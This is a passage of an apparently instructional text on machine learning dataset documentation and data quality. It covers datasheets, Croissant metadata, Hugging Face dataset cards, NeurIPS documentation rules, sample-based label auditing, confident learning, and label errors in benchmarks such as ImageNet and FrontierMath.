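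The conditions were favourable, however. Boyd had written the datasheet herself and acknowledged in it that the photographs showed mostly white men and that their subjects had not necessarily agreed to publication. She ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racism and policing were constantly in the news. She also found that asking people directly about ethics was a simpler way to get them to mention problems. Her interviews included such a question, and by the end of them all 12 participants without a datasheet had named a problem. The only participant who never named one had received a datasheet but had not opened it.

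### Do datasheets make their writers think?

Boyd's readers had a good datasheet, which she had written herself. Heger and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Datasheets for Datasets*, studied what happens when practitioners have to write their own. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, asked them to answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again.

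Of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. One participant, asked to describe the labels in a dataset, wrote, "Yes the comments are labeled." Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the data shouldn't be used for. Participants who didn't know an answer often left it blank, and only one of the 14 checked an answer with someone else. One of them explained, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

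Laziness is only part of the explanation. Participants who worked near the start of a data pipeline didn't know how others would clean and label the data, and those near the end didn't know how it was collected. In the comments project, the engineer who trains the model can't explain how the contractor recruited its annotators, and the contractor's project manager has never seen the swear-word list. Anyone who fills in the whole form alone will have to guess or leave gaps. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend giving each field to the person best placed to answer it, which seems right.

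A few participants said the exercise had made them reflect, even on other datasets. But participants generally didn't connect the questions with harm the data might cause until the interviewers prompted them, sometimes more than once. Pushkarna and colleagues report better results with Data Cards. Some creators, for example, began to consider why so many values in a dataset were unknown. But the form's inventors helped these teams, and most teams won't have that help.

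Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as an evaluation of datasheets. Participants got every question at once, in a 15-page Word document, when their data already existed, whereas Gebru and colleagues want teams to adapt the questions and answer them as they work. Most participants also chose datasets that grow continuously, although the form suits fixed ones. The study therefore doesn't show how datasheets perform under good conditions. But companies that introduce datasheets by emailing the questions to busy staff, as plenty would, should expect similar results.

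### Documenting an old dataset

BookCorpus shows how much a later team can recover about a dataset when the original team has left few records. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected its free, self-published books from the website Smashwords, for software that matched books with films. They described the dataset in a short paragraph and six statistics. Google later used BookCorpus to train BERT, an influential language model, and OpenAI used it for early GPT models.

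Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, wrote the missing datasheet for BookCorpus. The dataset no longer had an official public copy, so they downloaded the files through a security hole in the original researchers' website, which they reported to the researchers. The original description listed 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different ones. The rest were duplicates, apparently because the researchers had sorted the files into folders by genre and many books belonged to more than one. Another 98 files were empty. Romance made up 26% of the collection, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. Many books also contained notices forbidding redistribution, and one sentence from these notices appeared 111 times.

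Bandy and Vincent found all this by examining the files and comparing them with the website. They had much less success with questions about people and events, answering "Unknown" when asked who had collected the books and for what pay, when the collection took place, and whether anyone had kept the raw data. Only the original researchers could have answered these questions, and they had not published the answers.

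Their datasheet also overestimates the number of authors who wrote the books. It gives about 3,490 instead of about 3,210 because the calculation uses 7,815 books rather than 7,185. The error does little harm, but it is an example of why documentation needs to be checked as well as data.

### Croissant, a format for software

A datasheet is prose, so a program can't easily search 10,000 of them for datasets with a certain licence. Croissant is a metadata format that records facts about a dataset in fixed fields that software can read. A working group of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, developed it. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) describes four layers of fields and an extension for responsible AI. A Croissant file for the comments dataset might hold the following.

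| Part | What it covers | Entry for the comments dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset metadata | Name, creator, licence, version | "Abusive comments, version 1.2, research use only" |
| Resources | The files and where to find them | The address of the comments file, and its checksum |
| Structure | How the files' contents form records | One record has a comment, five votes and a merged label |
| Semantics | What the fields mean in machine learning | The merged label is what the model should predict; another column marks training, validation and test data |
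| Responsible-AI extension | Collection, labelling, intended uses, personal data | Annotators' demographics: "unknown" |

The checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. If somebody alters one label, the code changes, so an engineer can check that she has the same file as her colleagues. The structure and semantics fields let common machine learning tools load the dataset without custom code. As *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains, the format leaves the data files unchanged. It also builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines already use to index web pages. Large dataset websites could therefore adopt the format easily, and by 2024 three of them offered Croissant descriptions of more than 400,000 datasets.

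The extension draws on datasheets and Data Cards. It has fields for when and how people collected the data, which platform the annotators used, who the annotators were, what the data are for and whether they contain sensitive personal information. Its designers also intended it for fairness checks and legal compliance. Several of these fields accept free text, including "unknown", so software can confirm that an entry exists but not that it is informative.

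Akhtar and colleagues tested 16 of the fields on ten popular datasets. Three people described each dataset independently, and the researchers measured how closely their wording matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.55 for the core fields and 0.41 for the responsible-AI fields. For the annotators' demographics, the median across the ten datasets was 0.05. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that wording is a crude measure of agreement, because people can say the same thing in different words. But the participants also reported that information about annotators and personal data was often missing from the existing documentation or hard to extract, and a field for the annotators' background doesn't help if nobody asked them about it. All nine participants were volunteers from the Croissant community, so outsiders might find the task harder.

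### What should software fill in?

Gebru and colleagues argue against automating datasheets because automation, though convenient, removes the occasion for creators to think about their choices and change them. Croissant's developers welcome automation. Dataset websites can produce much of a Croissant description from information they already hold, and an editing program detects the files and their structure from a user's upload.

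Gebru and colleagues care most about reflection, whereas Croissant's developers want people and programs to be able to find, load and compare datasets. The two groups also disagree less than they seem to, because Croissant's editing program still guides users through the responsible-AI fields, which software can seldom fill in from the data alone.

The practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study wanted as much automation as possible, both to save time and because they worried that written documentation would go out of date. Several also trusted the code that had produced a dataset more than any description of it. They have a good case for simple facts, such as whether a dataset contains duplicates. Bandy and Vincent confirmed the duplicates in BookCorpus with a standard program that compares files. The researchers who created BookCorpus could have answered a question about redundant data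 in good faith and still missed thousands of copies.

Heger and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software handles the simple tasks and people remain responsible for the rest. In *Dataset Context(ualisation) in Documentation*, Alkemade, Candela and colleagues (2026), who have used datasheets and a related template, similarly recommend a balance between free text and fields that different systems can exchange. They are building a tool with structured fields but also stress the value of what people contribute.

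When software can answer a question from the files, it is safer to have an engineer add a sentence on what the answer means for anyone who splits the data or trains a model on them than to let the software answer alone. For the comments dataset, a program could easily have found that there was no column for users and filled in "No" under relationships between items. The answer would have been correct, but nobody would have stopped to think about the man with 300 abusive comments. An engineer who has to add a sentence may still write something useless, but she will have had to consider the question.

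## How often datasets are documented, and how well

The large audits of dataset documentation measure whether it exists and is complete, but provide very little evidence about whether it is accurate. Suppose the platform publishes its 20,000 comments with a page of documentation stating that five annotators labelled each comment. A program can confirm in a second that the page exists, and can check fairly easily that every section contains text. To check the claim about the annotators, an auditor would need the contractor's records, which might show that 600 comments got only three votes because two annotators had quit.

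### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where many people share datasets, offers uploaders a template for a dataset card, a page that describes the dataset. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that on 4 July 2022, only 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets (28%) had a card with anything written on it.

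Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 321 non-empty cards. The table shows how often each section had some content, with examples of what the comments team might write there.

| Section of the card | What the comments team might write | Share with content |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "English comments from our platform, for training a model that finds abuse" | 68% |
| Structure | "Each row has a comment, five votes and a merged label" | 67% |
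| Additional information | The licence, and who put the dataset together | 46% |
| Creation | How the engineers chose the comments, and who labelled them | 17% |
| Considerations for use | "Do not use this to estimate how common abuse is" | 9% |

Only 12% of the dataset cards had any information about the annotators. Anyone who opens the files can write most of the structure section, but the creation section requires somebody who knows how the dataset was made.

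Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, repeated the count on 16 March 2023. Of the 24,065 datasets then on the site, 7,433 (31%) had a card with text, and another 6,578 had an empty card file. The documented share had barely changed in eight months, while the number of undocumented datasets had grown from about 4,800 to about 16,600.

These figures are less worrying for people who use popular datasets, which tend to be better documented. 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads, and datasets with documentation accounted for 95%. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Yang and colleagues can't tell from this whether good cards attract users or popular datasets attract people willing to write cards, though both seem likely.

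The study measured completeness with software that checked for the template's section titles and for text under them. A card with one vague sentence under each title would probably count as complete. Even on the 100 most popular cards, the section on considerations for use made up only 2.1% of the text, compared with 36% for the description and 34% for the structure.

### What closer reading finds

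*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) assessed 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its scoring guide, based partly on the work of archivists, has 19 dimensions, including ethical matters such as consent, the choice of sources, and whether the data represent the intended population. On each dimension, a dataset passes or fails a minimum standard, and then scores "none", "partial" or "full" on a higher one.

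Six of the 25 datasets had no datasheet or similar document, although NeurIPS asked for documentation. Because the sample is so small, the true share of datasets at the conference without one could be anywhere from about 10% to 45%. The other 19 had documents, but some teams had altered the standard questions and lost important details, and some answers were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

The raters often disagreed. When three of them scored one team's discussion of the harm its dataset might do, one gave it "full", another "partial" and the third "none". Across all dimensions, the rate of disagreement fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last round, which covered five datasets. By then the raters had revised the rubric several times and were discussing their disagreements. Trained raters can apparently learn to agree on what complete documentation looks like, but a conference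 reviewer with little time won't have had that practice.

*VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) proposes a documentation standard for medical images and scores four well-known datasets against 22 items from it. The brain-scan dataset BraTS scored highest, at 39%, and CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, scored lowest, at 20%. The four datasets averaged 29% overall and 8% on provenance, which here means who annotated each image, with what credentials and tool, on what date, and who reviewed the result.

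The totals are hard to interpret because the inventors of the standard did the scoring. They gave half marks for information that appeared only in an accompanying paper, and one of the 22 items is a marker file that none of these older datasets has. A low score may therefore mean only that a dataset doesn't match a new format. The provenance result is more convincing, since three of the four datasets had no provenance records for individual annotations.

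Muthu and Shalen also converted scans of 100 patients from another of the four datasets, LIDC-IDRI, to their format, and the result passed all 21 of their automated checks. But it lists the annotator only as "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel", because the original project had kept its radiologists anonymous. For 27 of the 89 patients with annotations, the radiologists' outlines of the same growths overlapped so little that Muthu and Shalen rate the agreement as poor. They write that their standard enforces the documentation of quality, not quality itself.

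Finding out whether documentation is accurate requires checking it against the data or asking the people who made the data. Bandy and Vincent did this for BookCorpus and found that the published number of books was more than 50% too high. An audit that checked only whether the documentation was complete would have missed this error.

### Fifty-one tools

Many tools for documenting datasets exist, but few people have adopted them. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026), which investigates why, reviewed 59 publications and found 51 tools, including questionnaires, programs and metadata formats. Thirty-one of the tools appeared between 2022 and 2024.

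One likely reason is that the inventors seldom worked with the people who would have to use the tools or others affected by them. For 30 of the 51 tools, the publications never mention involving such people in the design. The inventors of ten tools did involve them, but they described building what they heard into only two of those tools.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found that the original proposals for documentation tools generally included no evidence that the tools achieved their aims, with a few exceptions such as Data Cards. Most of the inventors justified their tools by appeal to transparency and accountability, but they had different ideas about how documentation would help. Some wanted dataset creators to reflect, some wanted users to be able to inspect datasets quickly, and others wanted to tidy up disorganised collections.

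Most of the review's argument is about work that the forms' inventors overlooked. Some of that work is time-consuming. One publication reports that creating a template for FactSheets, a form for describing AI systems, takes between six and 24 hours. Documentation also requires information that an institution has but an individual can't get, such as what the contractor pays its annotators. Some questions require ethical judgment. CrowdWorkSheets, the form about annotation, includes a question about whether some perspectives would be harmful to include, which few engineers are trained to answer.

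Automating dataset documentation may move the work to other tasks instead of removing it. If a language model describes a dataset, somebody has to check the description. The nutrition label's inventors planned to compare each dataset with a trusted reference dataset, which somebody would have to keep accurate.

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that researchers should pause designing new tools and study the organisations that are supposed to use them. They want companies and researchers to agree on what documentation is for and develop measures of its value that companies accept. They also want practitioners to organise, because an employee who presses the matter alone may be reassigned or fired.

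In the comments project, an individual solution would be to give the engineer a better form. An institutional solution might be a contract clause requiring the contractor to report its annotators' pay and native languages, some paid hours for the project manager to write things down, and a director who can hold back the dataset until the documentation is ready. The institutional solution fits the evidence better, since the practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study left blanks largely because they didn't know the answers and nobody rewarded them for finding out.

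However, the review infers the obstacles to adoption mainly from what the tools' inventors wrote. It didn't measure adoption or interview practitioners, so it can't show that the two tools shaped by their users' views are more widely used than the other 49. It covers only public material in English, so it leaves out the forms companies use internally. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also blame a gap between academia and industry, but researchers from industry contributed to 27 of the 59 publications.

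### What NeurIPS requires

A conference has some power over authors because it can reject their papers. NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. An early questionnaire, reproduced in the appendix of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), required authors to submit documentation but only recommended particular forms, such as datasheets. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules grew stricter. Authors had to specify a valid licence from 2022 and disclose any use of large language models from 2023.

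In 2025 the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track began to require a metadata file in the Croissant format. Its chairs, Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, wanted important datasets to receive "the recognition and scrutiny they deserve". Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026), in *Croissant Baker*, found no public address for a dataset in 14.5% of the 497 papers that the track accepted, often because the papers presented a method or a framework.

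For many of the other papers, the metadata probably took little work, because about two thirds of the public datasets were on Hugging Face, which generates Croissant files automatically from uploads. An author could probably meet the requirement without describing the annotators. Even so, in a survey after acceptance, 16% of authors reported difficulties with their submissions, mainly with hosting the data or producing the metadata (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026, *CroissantMiner*).

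For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets and extended the requirement to information that software can't read from the files. Its guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) require the core Croissant fields and a minimal set from the responsible-AI extension. The chairs, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), warned in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that submissions without these fields would be flagged during review. An online editor shows authors which fields are missing and has a section where they state which tasks the dataset was not designed for and when they expect it to fail. Uploaders to Hugging Face had usually left out this kind of warning.

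Asking authors to document their datasets does seem to have some effect. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 NeurIPS dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 with papers in data journals, which specialise in describing datasets. Limits on how far the data generalise appeared in 65% of the NeurIPS papers and 8% of the journal papers, and social concerns appeared in 58% and 12%. Some of this difference must come from the authors and their fields, since people who build models routinely think about generalisation. But the gap is so large that the conference's requests probably explain part of it.

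It is less clear that reviewers use the documentation authors provide. Winata and colleagues found that accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers were about equally likely to describe guidelines for collecting the data. This is equally consistent with the conference's policy working even on rejected papers, which is how they interpret it, and with reviewers ignoring the guidelines when deciding which papers to accept. They also write that reviewers often lack the time and tools to interpret dataset metadata.

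### CroissantMiner and DataRubrics

Software might be able to fill in the fields that authors leave empty. CroissantMiner takes a paper about a dataset and produces a Croissant record with 30 fields, 20 of them from the responsible-AI extension. The simplest version converts the paper to plain text, removes the references and sends the rest to a language model all at once, with a long prompt. The prompt defines each field, gives good and bad examples, and tells the model to use no outside knowledge and to leave a field empty if the paper contains no answer. A program then checks the format of the result.

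Arda and colleagues needed correct answers to test such systems, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft records for 102 papers and 22 volunteers check the drafts against the papers. Each entry received at least three ratings, and the majority usually decided. Arda and colleagues then tested other models on 88 of the papers. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1, with 0.752 on the core fields and 0.687 on the responsible-AI fields.

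The score of 0.709 includes half points for near misses on the longer fields, so it isn't the share of answers that were right. Another language model, GLM-5, graded those longer answers. On 200 test answers, many of them difficult, it agreed with the human verdict 71.5% of the time, about as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When it disagreed with the humans, it was usually more lenient, so the scores on the responsible-AI fields are probably a little too high.

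Arda and colleagues also tried four more elaborate designs, which divided the work among several steps or several calls to the model. With the same model, all four did worse, scoring between 0.566 and 0.652. The answer to one question is often scattered across a paper, and the divided systems more often missed parts of it. Of the errors volunteers found in the original drafts, they marked 43% as incomplete answers and about 10% as made up.

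Newer models may well score higher at extraction, but they can't extract details that a paper leaves out. For 28% of the entries in the 102 papers, the paper contained no answer, so the correct output was a blank. Among the responsible-AI fields, the figure was 36%. Fewer than a quarter of the 602 papers in the full collection stated when the data had been collected.

Winata and colleagues propose DataRubrics, a system meant to help reviewers judge datasets. They object that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality. Their rubric has ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the annotators, the annotation guidelines and quality assurance. One model identifies dataset papers by title and abstract, another converts the PDFs into clean text, and GPT-4.1 mini assigns labels on each dimension. It must give a reason for every label and cite the relevant part of the paper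 so reviewers can check it.

Winata and colleagues also had experts apply the rubric to 100 NeurIPS papers by hand, with a second expert checking each paper. When they later re-examined 100 of these annotations with the help of the model's output, 26% were still wrong. Many of the errors came from confusing labels written by people with labels generated by models, and the automatic system made similar mistakes. This is good evidence that careful people misread papers, but it doesn't establish how accurate the model is.

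Both systems work from what the authors wrote. If the comments team writes in its paper that every comment had five annotators, CroissantMiner will copy that claim into the metadata even when it works perfectly, although 600 of the comments had only three. DataRubrics will credit the team with quality assurance if the paper describes any, whether or not the team did it.

Software that reads the data directly avoids this problem, but only for part of the record. Croissant Baker, built by Al Attrach and colleagues, works out a dataset's structure from its files. In a test on 25 NeurIPS datasets, it produced a valid record for 24, and its data types matched those in the authors' own Croissant files for 97.9% of the 235 fields that could be compared. Since Hugging Face hosted all 25 datasets, software may also have generated some of the files used for comparison. Al Attrach and colleagues leave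 the description, licence and creators for people to supply, because software can't safely infer them from the files.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The threshold of three votes in the comments project shows how far such inference can go. If the published dataset includes all five votes, a program can compare them with the merged labels and work out the rule, but not why the team chose it. The files would be the same whether the team followed common practice or calculated that its moderators could handle a queue of 2,000 comments but not the 3,500 that a threshold of two would have produced.

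The reason for the threshold matters to anyone who reuses the data. If it was chosen because the number of moderators was limited, a platform with twice as many should probably lower it. A language model asked to explain the rule would probably give the sensible answer that majority voting reduces the effect of individual mistakes, which may have had nothing to do with the decision. Readers who find a plausible guess have no cause to ask somebody for the real reason, as they would if the field were blank. Arda and colleagues are right to recommend that systems leave a field empty when the evidence is unclear.

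Software can do better at recovering a reason that was recorded outside the paper. For example, a program with access to the contractor's messages could find the project manager's reply about sarcasm and its date. But if two engineers settled the threshold over lunch, the reason exists only in their memories, and people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were.

Automation would therefore help most if teams ran it while they were still working on the dataset. It could fill in documentation fields from the files and the draft paper, list the fields that remain empty, and send each question to the person most likely to know the answer. For example, an engineer who had set a threshold that week could explain it in one sentence.

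## Measuring and testing data quality

A team can document a dataset honestly and in full and still have bad data. To find out, somebody has to decide what would count as bad and then test the data. Researchers have long defined data quality as "fitness for use", a phrase that *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) takes from work by Wang and Strong in the 1990s. By this standard, the same 20,000 comments can be good enough for queuing but not for deleting.

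### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A dataset can be fit for use in some respects and not in others.

| Property | Meaning | How the comments dataset could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The entries are correct | An annotator clicks "not abusive" on a threat by mistake |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing | Some comments have three votes instead of five |
| Reliability | Repeating the work gives the same result | A second contractor finds far more abuse in the same comments |
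| Validity | The data measure what they are meant to measure | Annotators mark all swearing, including friendly swearing |
| Fidelity | The data represent the part of the world that matters | Every comment comes from the week of an election |

Completeness depends on context. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* that a laptop's entry in a shop's catalogue isn't incomplete because it lacks a shoe size. Reliability and validity are easy to confuse. Hardt and Recht compare reliability to variance, the scatter of repeated measurements, and validity to bias, a consistent error in one direction. Annotators who mark every swear word as abusive will agree almost perfectly, so their labels are reliable, but the labels aren't valid because they measure swearing rather than abuse.

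The quality of arrest records depends on what they are used for. Suppose a police force records every arrest with the right name and date, and any two clerks would enter an arrest in the same way. These records would be excellent for planning how many cells a station needs but a poor measure of crime, because police never arrest many of the people who commit crimes. Yet courts and parole boards use software that estimates a person's risk of being arrested again, and often treat the result as the risk of another crime.

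*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The share that led to an arrest varied widely by place and type of offence. Within states, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but for robbery and assault they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates. Much of that gap arose because arrests were rarer in places where more of the offenders were Black. Software trained on arrests could therefore badly underestimate the risk of reoffending for some groups, such as sex offenders. The study could count only crimes that police knew about, so the true arrest rates are probably lower.

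Statistics can sometimes expose an invalid measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a test of whether a model meant to predict re-arrest is better at predicting something it shouldn't, such as whether a defendant is under 25. A model that fails has a problem, but one that passes may still be invalid in other ways.

Data needs its own tests even when a model trained on it scores well. Aroyo and colleagues warn that such scores measure how well the model fits the dataset and reveal little about how well the dataset fits the world. If the annotators consistently missed sarcastic abuse, the model will learn to miss it too, and its answers on those comments will be marked correct because the test labels contain the same mistake.

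### Checks that a program can run

The easiest tests check format. An engineer writes a schema, a list of the columns a dataset should have and the values each may contain, and a program looks for violations. In the comments project, every comment should have five votes, every vote should be "abusive" or "not abusive", the merged label should match the majority, and no comment should appear twice.

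Schelter and colleagues at Amazon built a system for testing data quality, now available as the Deequ software library. They described its checks as "unit tests" for data, after the small automatic tests that programmers write for code. The user states what the data should look like, and the system works out how to check it. It can't detect every kind of error. For example, a check that a shirt's listed colour is a real colour would reject "XL" but accept "blue" for a red shirt.

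Distribution checks are harder, because they compare a whole batch of data with earlier batches. In one of Schelter and colleagues' examples, a video service collects viewing logs, and the system issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error if it is more than four. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation runs similar checks for machine learning, such as comparing a model's training data with the data it receives once it is in use. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input can cancel out any gain from a better algorithm.

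Suppose annotators usually label about 10% of the comments in each batch as abusive, but label 17% in the latest batch. A new annotator may have misread the guidelines, or a football final may have led to more abusive comments. An automated check can flag the increase but can't determine its cause, so someone has to read the comments, and people soon stop reading if most alarms are false. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that improved precision, the share of alarms that point to a real problem, by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method at a large technology company.

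### Re-checking a sample

To check the labels, someone competent has to read the comments and label them again. Doing this for all 20,000 comments would cost too much, so the platform takes a random sample. Suppose its contract allows at most 2% of the labels to be wrong. An experienced moderator labels 150 randomly chosen comments without seeing the contractor's answers, then finds that the contractor labeled all 150 correctly.

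If a fraction *p* of all the labels is wrong, a randomly chosen label is right with probability 1 − *p*, and all 150 in the sample are right with probability (1 − *p*)^150. This probability falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150), or about 1.98%. At any higher error rate, a sample with no errors would turn up less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1.98% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The platform can accept the delivery, though up to about 395 of the 20,000 labels could still be wrong.

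Contractors can often fail this test even when their work is better than the contract requires. A contractor with a true error rate of 1% would produce an error-free sample of 150 labels only 22% of the time. Checking 236 labels and allowing one mistake protects equally well against a 2% error rate and raises this contractor's chance of passing to 32%. To pass reliably, a contractor has to do much better than the contract requires or persuade the platform to check many more labels.

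A random sample also gives little information about rare classes. Only about 15 of the 150 comments will have the label "abusive", and even if all 15 labels are correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 18%. If the abusive examples matter most, the platform should draw a separate sample of 150 from them.

The calculation assumes that the moderator recognises every wrong label. If she misses half of them, a sample in which she finds no errors is compatible with an error rate of almost 4%. The calculation also assumes that she doesn't share the annotators' misunderstandings, and that each comment has one right answer, which is doubtful where informed people disagree.

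FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much a measured error rate can depend on the checker. The research organisation Epoch AI had experts review every problem, and a second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later allowed for an error rate of 10% and called this conservative. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced, on the page for its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a new version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the total. The collection had changed since the early reviews, and the reviewers may have counted errors differently, but an eightfold difference is hard to explain unless the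 first checkers missed many errors.

### Testing against the requirements

The hardest tests compare the dataset with what the team said it needed. Counting the abusive comments that contain no listed swear word is simple once the labels are right, but the specification may also require that "abusive" mean "a moderator would want to see this". To test that, the team could show moderators 300 unlabeled comments, ask which they would want in the queue, and compare their answers with the dataset. If the moderators want to see threats disguised as jokes and the annotators didn't label them abusive, the annotators may still have followed the guidelines perfectly. In that case, the team has to change the guidelines and probably pay to have some comments relabeled.

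*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in relabelling part of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used for years to compare image classifiers. The team trained seven annotators and assumed that earlier research on ImageNet's faults would be enough to write reliable guidelines in advance, but it wasn't. Annotators first had to label every visible object, including specks that people could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. The labels then depended on how hard each annotator had looked, so the team changed the requirement to objects that stand out on first viewing. It also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face.

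No acceptance test would have prevented this, because the team learned what it needed only by labelling. That is a good reason to test a small first batch against the requirements before ordering the rest.

### Confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding labels that are probably wrong, so that people can check those first. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang designed it to work with almost any model that gives a probability for each possible label (*Confident Learning*, 2019).

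1. Engineers divide the comments into, say, five parts. They train a model on four parts and use it to predict the labels of the fifth, then repeat this until every comment has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. They calculate a threshold for each label. The threshold for "abusive" is the average probability of "abusive" that the models gave to comments carrying that label. Suppose it is 0.40, because abuse is rare and the models are cautious about it, while the threshold for "not abusive" is 0.95.
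3. For each comment, they look for labels whose probability reaches the threshold. If more than one does, they take the most probable. If none does, they leave the comment out of the count.
4. They count the comments for each combination of given label and likely label. Comments where the two differ are suspected errors. After scaling the counts to match the size of each class, they can estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
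5. They rank the suspects and either remove the worst from the training data or send them to a person.

| Given label | Probability of "abusive" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not abusive | 0.45 | Suspected error: 0.45 is above the threshold for "abusive" |
| Abusive | 0.10 | Not counted: neither label reaches its threshold |
| Abusive | 0.03 | Suspected error: the probability of "not abusive" is 0.97 |

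The first row shows why the thresholds help. The models gave this comment a higher probability of being harmless than abusive, so a rule that picked the most probable label would not have flagged it. But its 0.45 probability of being abusive is higher than the average for comments that people labeled abusive.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an example's true class. It allows for annotators mistaking leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but not for some leopards being harder to recognise than others. In the comments, annotators will miss sarcastic abuse more often than plain threats, and if they miss nearly all of it, the models will learn to treat it as harmless and flag none of it.

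In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten widely used datasets. They showed each suspected error to five workers on a crowdsourcing site and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. For two very large datasets, they checked only a random sample of the suspected errors. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For ImageNet it was about 6%.

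Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. But the larger models had learned more of the systematic mistakes, so on the mislabelled examples they matched the wrong labels more often than small models did, and the corrected labels less often. When Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of originally mislabelled examples in ImageNet by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company with messier data than ImageNet could therefore have chosen the worse model. These models are now old, but a test with wrong labels can still reward models for reproducing its mistakes.

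The 2021 error rates were minimums, because nobody checked the examples that the method had not flagged. On CIFAR-10, the workers confirmed only 54 of 275 flags. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flagged in that dataset did not match the ones people recognised. Volkov and colleagues had people examine ImageNet's validation images from scratch and put the share of wrong labels at about 12%, double the earlier figure. A third of the images also showed objects from more than one category.

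### Wrong answers in newer benchmarks

Benchmarks for language models have similar faults, and people often build new ones from old ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, cite a 2025 study by Gema and colleagues that found enough errors in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, to change the ranking of language models. Land and Bikel's own audit covered seven benchmarks and 114 models, using a technique from school exam design that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Abler models are normally more likely to give the official answer, so when they are less likely to give it, that answer is probably wrong.

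In one such case, the official answer stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Of the 200 items the method ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Some of the mistakes came unchanged from datasets that the benchmark makers had reused. To decide which labels were wrong, Land and Bikel mostly relied on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. The 95% figure therefore partly measures how well one set of models agrees with another.

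Selecting hard questions can raise the share of wrong labels in a benchmark. Benchmark makers often keep the items that current models get wrong, but a model also appears to fail when the answer key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested this on ImageNet with 66 classifiers. People had found wrong labels on 11.1% of all images, but on 61% of those that every classifier got wrong. Only 11% of the images that every classifier got wrong roughly matched what people imagine a hard image to be, with a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier showed any sign of recognising.

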